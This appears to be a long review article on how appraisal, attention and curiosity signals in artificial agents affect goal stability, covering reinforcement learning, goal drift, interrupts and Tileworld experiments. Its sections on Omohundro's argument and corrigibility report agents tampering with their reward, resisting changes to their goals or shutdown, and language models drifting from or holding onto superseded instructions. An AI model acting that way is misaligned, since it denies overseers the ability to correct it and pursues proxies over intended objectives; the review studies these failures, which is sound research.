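# Appraisal, Salience and Curiosity Signals in Artificial Agents and Their Effect on Goal Stability

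## Agents, goals and what it means for a goal to be stable

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and deals with the results. Examples include a chess program, a hospital robot that carries medicines, and a language model that trades shares through a software tool. Besides its assigned task, an agent may have signals that mark some events as important, surprising or worth a closer look, and that shift its effort from one goal to another. Emotion, attention and curiosity play roughly this role in animals. The neurologist Antonio Damasio, for example, described patients who failed at work and in social life after brain damage impaired their emotional processing.

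Observations like Damasio's led computer scientists, from the late 1990s on, to build similar signals into machines. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, found 52 papers on learning agents alone. Some researchers hoped for faster learning, some wanted robots whose internal state people could read, and some wanted to test psychological theories. These signals also create a control problem, because a signal that can interrupt an agent's task for a good reason, such as a low battery, can also interrupt it for a bad one, or keep the agent from ever returning to the task.

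An appraisal is an evaluation of an event against the agent's goals, covering how relevant and expected the event is and how far the agent can control it. In the psychological theory behind the term, each emotion has its own pattern of appraisals. Anger, for example, involves harm to one's goals, someone to blame, and at least some feeling of power. Salience is the degree to which a stimulus or goal draws attention and controls behaviour. Intrinsic reward is reward the agent computes from its own experience, such as the novelty of a place or the error in its last prediction, regardless of the task. Extrinsic reward is the reward the designer attaches to the task.

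### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Much of the formal work on these signals borrows its terms from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a stream of numbers. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent is in a state (the information about its situation on which it can act), takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and passes to a new state. Its policy is the rule that fixes, for every state, how likely it is to take each action. Later rewards count for less than early ones. If rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, the discounted return from step t is

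Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value function V(s) gives the return that the agent can expect, on average, from state s if it keeps to its policy. The agent does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them. A common method uses the temporal-difference error:

δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The first two terms are a new estimate of the value of state sₜ, made one step later using the reward the agent actually received. The last term is the old estimate. The error is positive when things have gone better than expected and negative when they have gone worse. The agent updates the old estimate by adding a fraction α of the error to it.

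Suppose a hospital robot carries medicine from the depot to the corridor and then from the corridor to the ward. It receives 10 points for handing over the medicine and nothing before that, and γ is 0.9. The corridor is worth 10 and the depot 0.9 × 10 = 9, but the robot initially estimates them too low, at 6 and 4. When it reaches the corridor, it receives nothing, and the error is 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4. With α at 0.5, its estimate for the depot rises from 4 to 4.7. When it delivers the medicine on the next step, the error is 10 − 6 = 4, and its estimate for the corridor rises to 8. After many runs the estimates settle at 9 for the depot and 10 for the corridor, and both errors are zero, although the robot still receives 10 points every time. If somebody then locks the ward and the run ends there, the error is −10. A signal based on the error therefore fades as the agent learns and returns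 when the world changes, while a signal based on the reward or the value persists after learning.

### Objective, reward and the goal of the moment

The word "goal" covers at least three things here, and they can differ. The objective is what the designer wants the agent to achieve, such as getting medicine to the patient who needs it. The reward is the number the agent receives, say 10 points whenever a sensor in the robot's tray registers that the parcel has gone. The current goal is what the agent is pursuing now, which may be something else, such as reaching the lift.

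A robot with that reward could earn its points by tipping the parcel out in the corridor. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) writes the designer's preferences as one reward function, r*, and the function that the agent optimises as another, r̂, which only approximates r* because the preferences are complex and hard to specify. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer made sure that the reward led to the right behaviour in the training situations they had in mind, but it may be a poor guide on a new kind of terrain. In the setting that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes, the designer may also observe more than the agent does. For example, a nurse can check which patient got the parcel, which a tray sensor can't detect.

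Goal stability is an agent's tendency to keep pursuing its objective, or to return to it, as circumstances and internal signals change. A very stable agent may still change its immediate goal every few seconds.

### Five kinds of change

An agent should be able to revise its goals. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. The tourist can take another road, book a later flight, or cancel the trip because of a storm at the destination. Each of these changes preserves a higher goal, either the holiday or the tourist's own safety. A tourist who refuses to leave the planned road misses the flight and loses the holiday. Reprioritisation is a change of this sort and is part of goal stability, because the weights of lower goals shift while the higher goal they serve stays fixed.

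An agent abandons a goal prematurely when it drops one that it could still reach and that the designer still wants. Cohen and Levesque proposed a criterion in 1990 for when an agent should give up a goal. As *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) restates it, an agent with a persistent goal stays committed until it believes either that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is unattainable. The designers of belief-desire-intention agents, programs that keep explicit records of their beliefs and commitments, made this criterion adjustable. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) lists blind, single-minded, open-minded, bold and cautious commitment. These strategies differ in how far success, impossibility, lost relevance and the effort of reconsidering can lead an agent to drop an intention. The best strategy depends on how quickly the world makes old plans obsolete. Kinny and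 Georgeff compared bold agents, which never reconsider, with cautious ones, which reconsider before every step of a plan. According to *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011), the bold agents did better in fairly static worlds and the cautious agents did better in fast-changing ones.

Goal drift occurs when an agent's behaviour gradually departs from the objective it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, imagine a coding agent that at first edits only the files it is allowed to touch, then little by little spreads into forbidden directories. They worry in particular about intrinsification, in which an agent adopts a means, such as making money, as a permanent end. Human groups do this too, and Chin and colleagues mention a research community whose aim slides from publishing good research to publishing as many papers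 as possible. The term "drift" may also cover separate faults. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), which deals with language-model agents on long tasks, separates commitment drift from binding drift. In commitment drift, the intention is missing from the text the model is working from, so a delivery robot would no longer have a delivery to make. In binding drift, the intention and its object are both still there, but the model has lost the link between them, so the robot might set off with the wrong parcel.

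In goal capture, one cue or signal takes over the agent's behaviour, so that it neglects the objective even though its stored goal may be unchanged. If an experimenter removes the cue, the agent may immediately resume pursuing the objective, so this is a fairly easy way to tell capture from drift.

Self-delusion occurs when an agent manipulates its own inputs to raise its measure of success without changing the world. Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its designer tells it to maximise the register, a small routine that keeps adding one will raise the count more than any amount of chess. Omohundro compares the robot to laboratory rats that pressed a button to stimulate their own pleasure centres and refused food. Defining the goal as games won in the world, rather than as the register's value, avoids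 this particular problem. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes such tampering with evidence or reward from an agent changing its own utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes.

### Three robots

Suppose that three robots leave the depot with medicines for the same ward.

Halfway through a delivery, a robot detects that its battery is nearly flat. It detours to recharge, then finishes the delivery an hour late. This is reprioritisation because the detour served the robot's objective, which it could not have achieved with a dead battery.

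Another robot goes to the charger in the same way and never comes back. Its behaviour alone doesn't show why, so one would have to check its task list or its log for the past month. If the pharmacy has cancelled the order, the robot was right to drop it. If the order stands, the ward is open and the robot deleted the task because of the interruption, that is premature abandonment. If over the past month it has gone to the charger earlier and earlier and stayed longer each time, until it seeks a full battery for its own sake, that is drift of the intrinsifying kind.

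The remaining robot stops at a screen in the corridor that shows a different picture every second, and it stays there even though its delivery is still on the list and its battery is fine. In this case, which is capture, the robot goes on to the ward if someone switches off the screen. It would be self-delusion if the robot counted deliveries with its camera, had found that some of the pictures look like a parcel on a patient's table, and stayed because its count was going up. Switching off the screen would not cure this for long, since the robot would have a reason to look for another such picture.

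For the first half hour, someone watching from the corridor could not tell the robot that will come back from the charger from the one that will not. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a command system that reorders priorities by itself. The system may have received new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and the resulting orders are the same in either case. Several criteria for goal drift have been proposed, but testers of such systems have not agreed on one. The practical answer, as far as there is one, is to intervene by refilling the battery, removing the cue or restating the order, and then see what the agent does next.

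Arike and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with language models that managed a simulated share portfolio. The models were given a lasting goal, such as low carbon emissions, but were told to put profit first until the fund's assets had passed a set level. The experiment tested whether they would then switch back. All the agents drifted more when the temporary phase had been longer. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models from 2025 and swapped the two goals. In one version, each model took over a run that a weaker model had begun. After the longest temporary phase, most of the models returned only partly to the lasting goal. They recognised that it was back in force and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the shares left over from the temporary goal.

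### Three questions for any signal

Every mechanism that marks events as important or pays the agent for curiosity faces the same three questions.

1. Does the agent return to its objective when the signal subsides?
2. Does the policy that maximises total reward, signal included, still maximise the original reward?
3. Can the signal grow without limit?

The hospital robot shows that the answers are independent of one another. Suppose the changing screen is in the depot, where delivery is worth 9, and the robot receives an intrinsic reward of b points for every step it spends there watching. Watching for one more step and then delivering is worth b + 0.9 × 9 = b + 8.1, so it is better than delivering now whenever b is above 0.9. If b stays at 1, watching forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which is more than the delivery, so a robot that maximises its total reward never leaves. The robot does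 not return to its delivery because the signal does not subside, and a small constant reward is enough to cause this without the signal growing.

If the signal habituates, meaning that it weakens with repetition, the robot might get 2 points for the first step of watching, 1 for the next, then 0.5, and so on. It watches for two steps and then leaves, because a third step would gain it only 0.5 points and the delay would lose it 0.9. Watching for two steps still maximizes total reward, but under the original reward that policy is worth only 0.81 × 9 = 7.29 instead of 9. Habituation therefore returns the robot to its objective but does not preserve the best policy. A two-step delay does not matter for a box of plasters but may matter a great deal for adrenaline.

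Whether the signal can keep growing determines whether the designer can outweigh it with a larger delivery reward. If the signal never exceeds 2 points per step, watching forever is worth at most 20 points. A delivery reward of 23 is worth 20.7 from the depot, so the robot sets off at once. If the signal has no ceiling, no delivery reward is large enough. The same is true of a signal that reinforces itself, where attention to a cue makes the cue more salient and so draws more attention.

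### Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals

At a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, Omohundro presented a well-known argument that capable agents will need little help to keep their goals stable.

1. The agent has a utility function, and it picks the actions that it expects to score best by that function.
2. Some of the actions open to it would change its own software or hardware, the utility function included.
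3. It can foresee what such a change would do, namely that its later self would act on the new function.
4. It judges that future by the utility function it has now.
5. A later self with a different utility function will nearly always achieve less of what the present function counts.

The agent will therefore rate nearly every change to its utility function as a bad action, avoid making it, and try to stop others from making one. Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist talks into burning books, after which it would act against everything it had cared about. He relies on expected utility theory for the first premise. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its fuel, so a system that can examine itself has an incentive to correct such faults.

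The argument depends largely on the premise that an agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now. If a chess robot that wins 100 games a week were changed to value checkers as well, it would win 50 games of each. The change would lower its weekly score from 100 to 50 under its present function, which counts only chess, but leave it at 100 under the new function, which counts both games. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, concludes that the robot would resist the change because it would mean less chess.

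Everitt and colleagues formalized the argument and found that it holds only if the agent foresees how modifying itself will change its later choices and judges the results by its present utility function. An agent that scores each future by whatever utility function it will have at the time does best by installing one that gives every outcome the maximum score. An agent that uses its present function but lacks foresight is indifferent to modifying itself and may damage its own goal by accident. Only an agent with both properties makes no harmful change to itself. The proof does not cover tampering with inputs, so a chess agent that perfectly preserves its goal could still rig the program that reports its wins.

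Omohundro allows exceptions. An agent may have reason to change its utility function if the function refers to its own stored form, if it takes up so much memory that deleting an unused part is worthwhile, or if adding a desire for revenge would deter attackers. In the 2013 piece he adds bargains made under pressure, such as a defeated military system that accepts partly altered goals to escape destruction. Other writers doubt how widely the general pattern holds. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats the preservation of final goals as one of several commonly proposed "convergent" goals, which would help an agent achieve almost any other aim. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects, in the related case of self-preservation, that what serves one of an agent's goals need not serve its goals taken together. The objection seems to apply to goal preservation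 too. A robot whose goals are to deliver medicines and to do as the pharmacist asks has a reason to protect its utility function and also a reason to let the pharmacist edit it.

For the signals discussed here, the larger limitation of Omohundro's argument is that it covers only changes that an agent evaluates as possible actions. The robot in front of the screen never evaluated whether to become a screen-watcher, and the share-trading models drifted without deciding to. A simple learning agent has no model of its own utility function to protect. The argument may well describe very capable planners, but it gives no assurance that goals will stay stable in agents whose goals can change without a decision.

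### A stable goal and a good goal

Omohundro presented goal preservation as a danger. His chess robot will try to stop people from unplugging it, because an unplugged robot wins no games, and he likens it to a paranoid sociopath fixated on chess. An agent like this preserves whatever utility function it has, even one that was wrong from the start. The robot that earns points by tipping out its parcels will therefore resist attempts to make it stop, and the more firmly it holds to that reward, the longer it will fail to pursue the intended objective.

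Designers sometimes get rewards wrong, so they need to be able to change them. An agent that readily accepts such correction is usually called corrigible. Everitt and colleagues concede that their well-behaved agent is not corrigible, because it will resist if the designers try to replace a mistaken initial utility function. It may also switch off its own value learning, and it may stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers the utility it expects. Such an agent could remove its own curiosity to protect its goal.

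Menon and colleagues see the same tension in language models. They consider drift a danger, but add that deceptive models currently pose less risk because they cannot hold a goal steadily over long contexts. They conjecture that models that resist drift may also resist correction, though their experiments measured drift and not whether a model accepts a legitimate change of goal from its designer. One test came close to measuring this by rewriting a model's original instructions partway through a run. Two of the models, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistently kept pursuing the old goal, so their runs look very stable when measured against the instructions they started with.

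Accepting correction does not guarantee good results either. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that corrigibility and net benefit to people are logically independent. An agent can obey every correction and do harm in between, or do good while ignoring everyone. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to construct goals that accept updates, so that agents can still learn the intended goal after mistakes in training. Its strict definition allows an update to any goal at any time. An agent built this way may still do serious damage before anyone asks for the update, or may prevent its own shutdown as a side effect of another action.

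## Emotion as an interruption of the current goal

A robot that breaks off a delivery to recharge needs a mechanism for setting one task aside for another. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, proposed that emotion is such a mechanism in people. He was responding to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected in 1963 that human thinking, unlike any existing computer program, is bound up with feelings and serves many motives at once. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) agreed that emotion played almost no role in existing programs and that most seemed to have a single motive, then described how to add emotion and multiple motives.

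Simon treats the brain as a serial processor, which does only a few things at a time. A hierarchy of routines governs its behaviour. The routine "walk to the 1400 block" calls the routine "walk the length of a block", which calls "step with left foot", and the processor keeps track of its place at every level. Everything such a system does serves the routine at the top of the hierarchy.

Simon lists four ways for a subgoal to end, since a routine that never ended would keep the system from meeting its other needs. A search for a chess move may end in achievement, when the program finds a checkmate, or in satisficing, when it finds a move that is good enough, such as one that wins a pawn. It may also end in impatience, when time runs out and the program takes the best move so far, or in discouragement, when a certain set of methods has failed. Impatience and discouragement are looser than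 Cohen and Levesque's later criterion for persistent goals, since an agent can run out of time or methods while the goal is still within reach. Stopping then does little harm if the goal is one chess move among many, but if the goal is a delivery, the agent could be giving up too soon.

When a routine ends, the agent turns to the next need in the queue. For a queue to work, Simon says, the needs together must take up only a small part of the agent's time, and the agent must notice each one well before it becomes critical. During a 40-minute delivery, a battery warning can wait in the queue if an hour of charge is left, but not if only 20 minutes are left. For needs that recur regularly, like sleep, a fixed timetable can supplement or replace the queue.

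### The interrupt

Real environments often don't meet these conditions, so Simon adds an interrupt system. A process must watch for anything urgent continuously, or nearly so, while the main task goes on, and it must be able to interrupt that task. The agent may later resume the task or abandon it.

The system serves three classes of need. Uncertain events in the environment produce "loud" stimuli, such as a sudden noise or movement. Physiological needs produce internal stimuli when a supply, such as food or water, is running out. Some associations in memory are also loud, as when a thought arouses anxiety.

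Simon identifies emotion with this mechanism. A sudden, intense stimulus replaces the current goals with new ones, arouses the body, and produces the feelings people report. He allows that the theory probably leaves out some emotions, such as intense pleasure in music, which need not interrupt anything. He thinks most interruptions are useful and can set off long, well-organised activity, as when a trained soldier hears approaching aircraft. They become harmful when the stimulus is both intense and persistent, because it keeps interrupting the response meant to deal with it.

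Learning usually reduces the need for interrupts. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, but with practice, talking and keeping balance become in effect a single routine. But learning can also make responses worse. If an agent fails to meet an urgent need and suffers for it, Simon expects its next response to be hastier and less suitable.

### Two needs and a margin

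In Simon's design for hunger and thirst, each drive has a level that rises with the hours of deprivation, and a threshold at which it becomes urgent and interrupts the current goal. This determines when the agent should turn to a need, but not how long it should stay with that need when another is nearly as pressing. Following the obvious rule of always serving the higher drive can be fatal.

Suppose a simulated animal has food and water two minutes' walk apart. Hunger and thirst each rise by 1 point a minute, except that eating or drinking lowers the relevant drive by 2 points a minute until it reaches 0. The animal dies if either drive reaches 30. It starts at the food with both drives at 10 and compares them once a minute while it is there.

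Under the bare rule, the animal dithers. It always attends to its most pressing need, but leaves as soon as the other drive is higher, so it never stays long enough to meet either need. After a minute of eating, hunger is 8 and thirst is 11, so it sets off and reaches the water with thirst at 13. Two minutes of drinking bring thirst down to 9, but hunger is now 12, so it walks back and arrives with hunger at 14. From then on, each two-minute stop lowers the two drives by 2 points in total, and each two-minute walk raises them by 4. The higher drive on arrival therefore rises by a point every trip, and after 71 minutes the animal dies of hunger on reaching the food.

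Now suppose the animal leaves only when the other drive is at least 10 points higher. It eats for four minutes, reaches the water with thirst at 16, and drinks for eight. From its third trip on, neither drive goes above 12. With a margin of 30 points, the animal eats until its hunger is gone, then stays beside the food while its thirst climbs. It dies after 20 minutes, sooner than the animal that dithered.

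| Lead the other drive needs | Behaviour | Highest drive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Dithering: half its time spent walking | Rises 1 point per trip | Dies after 71 minutes |
| 10 points | Timely switching: a fifth of its time spent walking | 16 at first, later 12 | Survives |
| 30 points | Neglect: never leaves the food | 30 | Dies after 20 minutes |

In this world any margin from 4 to 27 points keeps the animal alive, but the range depends on how long a switch takes. If the food and water are five minutes apart, an animal with a margin of 10 dithers slowly between them and dies after about two and a half hours. A designer who fixes the margin in advance therefore needs to know roughly how long a switch will take.

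Emotion may serve some of the same purpose as a margin. In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) extended Simon's theory by proposing that emotions maintain a new priority as well as introduce it. In their account, a simple signal spreads through the whole system and puts it into one of about five modes. The mode lasts until the agent satisfies the new priority or gives it up. For example, someone watching television alone who hears a door open will stay wary for a while after the fright.

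In this theory, each emotional mode arises when a plan's prospects change. Anxiety follows a threat to self-preservation and makes the agent stop, watch and perhaps escape. Sadness arises when a major plan fails, and leads to inactivity or a search for a new plan. Anger and happiness, by contrast, can keep an agent on its current goal. Anger arises when a plan is frustrated and may lead the agent to try harder, while happiness arises when subgoals are going well and leads it to carry on.

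Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) object in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* that people pass through many such junctures without emotion, and can replan coldly even when the goal is very important. This objection counts against treating the modes as a full theory of emotion. It matters less for the design problem, because an agent that replans coldly still needs something to stop it from switching back immediately.

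### Insistence and the attention filter

The animal in the example knew the exact level of both drives. Most agents have to judge a new motive before they know much about it, and judging it carefully takes attention away from the current task. Beaudoin and Sloman therefore put a filter in front of the slower processes that evaluate motives and make plans. A motive gets through only if its insistence exceeds the filter's threshold, which the agent can raise while it is busy with something important.

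Insistence is a quick, rough estimate of how important and urgent a motive is. Importance depends on what the agent values, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A goal that serves a very important end may still matter little if there are other ways to reach that end. Urgency may come from a final deadline, such as a train leaving in fifteen minutes, or from a gradual loss, such as the five marks a student loses for each day an essay is late. Working out importance and urgency properly would defeat the purpose of a filter, so the agent has to rely on insistence, which can be wrong.

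Suppose the insistence threshold is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. A tax return with an importance of 9 but an insistence of 3 does not get through, so the person forgets to file it. A tune with no importance and an insistence of 8 gets through repeatedly. *Mental Perturbance* (Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska, 2020) uses such an "earworm" as its extreme case of a motivator that is insistent without being important, urgent or a strong influence on behaviour. It also describes the opposite error, in which a hungry agent under attack raises its threshold and may fail to notice a rare chance to feed. Raising the threshold is usually the right choice in that situation, but no quick filter can avoid both kinds of mistake.

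Beaudoin and Sloman planned to study these trade-offs in a simulated nursery. A "nursemaid" program would look after robot babies that could fall into ditches, injure one another or run out of battery. Simple robot nannies would send it more reports of trouble than it could handle, so it would have to ignore some, postpone others and sometimes drop a plan that had become pointless, such as rescuing a baby that had already died.

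A filter can also fail after the agent has decided against a motive. Insistence depends on a quick rule, not on the agent's considered decision, so the rejected motive may come back and divert attention again. Beaudoin and colleagues call this perturbance, a state in which insistent motives tend to disturb a person's planning and decision-making even when the person tries to prevent or postpone them. The person may continue the current task but work more slowly or cautiously, because the motive uses some of the attention the task needs. Simon's theory deals with outright interruption and does not cover this case.

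In perturbance, an agent has decided to do one thing but keeps attending to another, unlike the simulated animal, whose dithering followed its own rule exactly. If the distraction also takes over the agent's behaviour, the result is goal capture.

An agent can develop perturbance even if nobody designed it to. Beaudoin and colleagues compare it to thrashing in a computer, which can happen when the machine has too many tasks for its resources. Sloman and Monica Croucher had argued in 1981 that robots with many motives and limited resources in an unpredictable world would be prone to such states for the same reason. The argument is plausible for any agent whose filter works independently of its decisions, but it is not evidence of how often perturbance would occur or how much harm it would do.

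The evidence so far comes mainly from human cases. Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996), in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, interpret grief in this way. In their account, a mourner's attachment to the dead person keeps producing insistent thoughts and wishes, and the mourner partly or wholly loses control of attention. They present their architecture as an early step in a search for better ones and do not claim that the human mind contains it. Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996), in *Commentary on "Towards a design-based analysis of emotional episodes"*, criticise the model's notions of perturbance and self-control. They also argue that the model reduces grief to a need for mental reorganisation and so neglects other functions grief may have.

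### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

How readily an agent should reconsider its goals is partly an empirical question. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out that deliberation takes time, and that the world may change in the meantime and undermine the assumptions behind it. But an agent that never deliberates may keep following a plan that no longer serves its purpose.

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built the Tileworld, a simulation for measuring this trade-off. An agent scores points by carrying tiles across a grid to fill holes while avoiding obstacles. The experimenter sets how quickly objects appear and disappear. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version to compare bold and cautious agents. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed quickly.

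In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge tested the same two strategies on a 20-by-20 grid where the agent only had to reach the holes. They varied the world's rate of change from 1 to 80 and the time needed to make a plan from 0 to 4 steps, and ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps. Their main measure was effectiveness, the agent's score as a share of the score it could have achieved.

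When planning took no time, the bold agent did better up to a rate of change of about 28, and the cautious agent did better beyond that. Frequent reconsideration helped in the faster worlds because holes often vanished or nearer ones appeared while the agent was on its way. When each plan took 4 steps to make, frequent reconsideration hurt the cautious agent badly, because it stopped to make a new plan after every step it took. The bold agent's advantage in slow worlds when planning took no time is harder to explain. Schut and Wooldridge cite the intuition that an agent should stick to its plan if the world is unlikely to change, but in that case a new plan should be much like the old one and take no time to make.

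They also built an adaptive agent that decides at each step whether reconsidering is worthwhile. It divides the average distance to a square on the grid by the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated, and reconsiders if the result is less than its distance from the current hole. If the current hole is 6 squares away, the average distance is 10 and one new hole has appeared, the agent carries on, because 10 is more than 6. If two new holes have appeared, the result falls to 5 and it reconsiders. This agent outperformed both others at every rate of change when planning took no time. When planning took 4 steps, it scored about as well as the bold agent but moved far less. However, the experimenters told it how frequently holes would come and go, which agents outside a simulation often don't know.

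Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* replicated, in a richer Tileworld, Kinny and Georgeff's result that commitment improves an agent's performance. The agent had to maintain its fuel supply and build stockpiles as well as fill holes, and it scored more for tiles of the right shape. Its filter screened out options that conflicted with its existing plans, unless an option looked important enough to override the filter. This override plays much the same role as Simon's interrupt. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 clock ticks, where one tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance.

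The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed at every rate of change. The difference was clearest at a rate of 20 (t = 7.00) and was not statistically significant in the slowest world (t = 1.12) or the fastest (t = 0.71). In slow worlds, agents had few new options to filter out and enough time to consider them. As the world sped up, the time saved by not reconsidering became more valuable, but so did the opportunities that a committed agent missed. At the highest rates, both agents failed at nearly everything. Increasing commitment had diminishing returns and, beyond a certain point, no effect.

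Schut and Wooldridge found rates of change at which the least committed agent did best, but Pollack found none. The time needed for reasoning probably explains much of the difference. Schut and Wooldridge's least committed agent, which they call cautious, did best when planning took no time, whereas agents in Pollack's world had less time to act the longer they reasoned. The two studies also used different tasks and measured change differently, so a rate of 20 in one need not match a rate of 20 in the other.

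All these agents switched between holes or tasks, but none could change its objective of scoring points. The experiments therefore measure how well an agent times these switches, not whether frequent interruption can gradually weaken the objective itself.

### The case that interrupts protect long-term goals

Simon's theory suggests an argument that an agent with interrupts should achieve its long-term goals more often than one without them. An agent can attend to only a few things at a time. If it dealt with its needs in a queue, it would miss the deadlines of some urgent ones, and would then fail at its long-term goal too. An interrupt detects these needs in time for the agent to meet them, and the agent then returns to what it was doing.

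The premise about limited attention is fairly secure. Simon supports it with evidence that people can hold only a few items in attention at once. He also argues that interdependent parts working in parallel need a coordinator, which will itself work serially. Beaudoin and colleagues assume more parallel processing than Simon does, and a computer may allow still more, but a robot with one body cannot be at the charger and in the ward at the same time.

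Whether a queue would miss important deadlines depends on the environment. Simon accepts that a leisurely response is adequate in a mild environment. A robot that makes short trips and has a large battery could check its charge between deliveries and never need an interrupt.

Missing an urgent need also does not always endanger the long-term goal. A delivery robot with a flat battery cannot finish its delivery, but ignoring a ringing telephone in the corridor does not affect the delivery. Even the battery matters less if another robot can take over the parcel, which is Beaudoin and Sloman's point about goals that have alternatives. The premise holds for needs that the goal depends on, and designers who give agents other urgent needs put the goal at some risk.

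The claim that interrupts detect the right needs is weaker. Simon observes that people are more likely to notice intense and unexpected stimuli. Danger is often intense and unexpected, but so is a screen that shows a new picture every second. The agent may learn to ignore the screen through repetition, although Simon's account also allows for learning that makes responses worse. Better appraisal of what an event means for the agent's goals would help, but it would delay the interrupt.

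For an interrupt to protect the original goal, the agent must also return to that goal afterwards. The interrupt does not ensure this, since Simon's requirements are met whether the agent resumes the old task or abandons it. To resume, the agent must have stored its place in the task, and something must prompt it to retrieve that record once the urgent need has passed. It should then check whether the goal still stands, since the pharmacy may have cancelled the order during the recharge. Even then, the agent may make little progress if the same motive interrupts again a minute later, so the protection depends on the filter and the switching margin as much as on the interrupt.

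## Appraisal in cognitive architectures

Simon's interrupt responds to loud stimuli, which are often unrelated to an agent's goals. Appraisal theory, which psychologists developed to explain why people react differently to the same event, lists more things an agent could check before it changes what it is doing. Researchers have built the theory into cognitive architectures, which are general designs for an agent's memory, perception and decision-making that stay the same from task to task. Two of the resulting models, one built in the Soar architecture and the other called EMA, are detailed enough to show which steps redirect the agent's attention and which change its goal.

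### The dimensions of appraisal

The psychologist Richard Lazarus described emotion as a cycle. A person appraises how an event bears on their goals and then copes with it, either by acting on the situation or by changing how they interpret it. Both responses change what there is to appraise, so the cycle begins again. *A Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion* (Gratch and Marsella, 2004) gives the example of a driver who feels guilty about causing an accident. The driver may try to make amends or shift the blame to the other driver.

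Klaus Scherer, another psychologist, divided appraisal into 16 dimensions in four groups. The textbook chapter *Cognitive Appraisal Theory* presents the groups as questions that a person answers about an event, roughly as follows.

| Group | Dimensions | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Suddenness, unfamiliarity, unpredictability, intrinsic pleasantness, goal relevance | Does this matter to me? |
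| Implication | Who caused it, with what motive, outcome probability, discrepancy from expectation, conduciveness to goals, urgency | What does it mean for my goals? |
| Coping potential | Control, power, adjustment | Can anyone change it, can I, and could I live with it? |
| Normative significance | Fit with internal standards, fit with external standards | Is it acceptable to me and to others? |

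*A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion* (Marinier, Laird and Lewis, 2009) uses a version of Scherer's scheme in which the patterns for fear and hot anger both include a sudden, unexpected event that is highly relevant to the person's goals. A frightened person has very little power over the event, and an angry one has a lot. Sadness and despair both involve an outcome that is almost certain and beyond the person's control, but despair is more urgent and the person is far less able to adjust.

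### Appraisal as part of Soar's control cycle

Soar is an architecture in which rules propose operations and the agent carries out one at a time. Marinier and colleagues combined it with a control cycle that Allen Newell, one of Soar's creators, had proposed for any agent that responds to its surroundings. They argue that the cycle can't run without judgements about relevance, expectation and control, and that these judgements are the appraisals. On this view, emotion is a by-product of ordinary control and needs no separate module.

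1. Perceive and Encode turn raw input into a description of each stimulus, and rate its suddenness, unpredictability, intrinsic pleasantness and goal relevance.
2. Attend picks one stimulus by a weighted random draw, in which more extreme ratings carry more weight.
3. Comprehend works out what the chosen stimulus means. It rates conduciveness, control and power, identifies a cause, and measures the discrepancy from the agent's last prediction.
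4. Intend chooses an action and predicts its result, with an outcome probability that carries over to the next pass.
5. Decode and Motor carry out the action.

The remaining function, Tasking, creates and removes goals. It competes with Attend, so on any pass the agent either examines a stimulus or revises its goals. The model covers 11 of Scherer's 16 dimensions. It leaves out urgency and adjustment, among others, so the agent cannot take account of a deadline or of whether it could adjust to a failure.

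The appraisals of the stimulus that the agent is attending to make up its current emotion. Their intensity is

I = [(1 − OP)(1 − DE) + OP × DE] × A

where OP is the outcome probability, DE is the discrepancy from expectation, and A is the average of the other numerical appraisals. (Those that run from −1 to 1, such as conduciveness, enter the average at half their absolute size.) The part in square brackets measures surprise. If the agent was 90% sure of its prediction, surprise is 0.9 when the prediction fails completely and 0.1 when it comes true. If the agent was only 50% sure, surprise is 0.5 either way.

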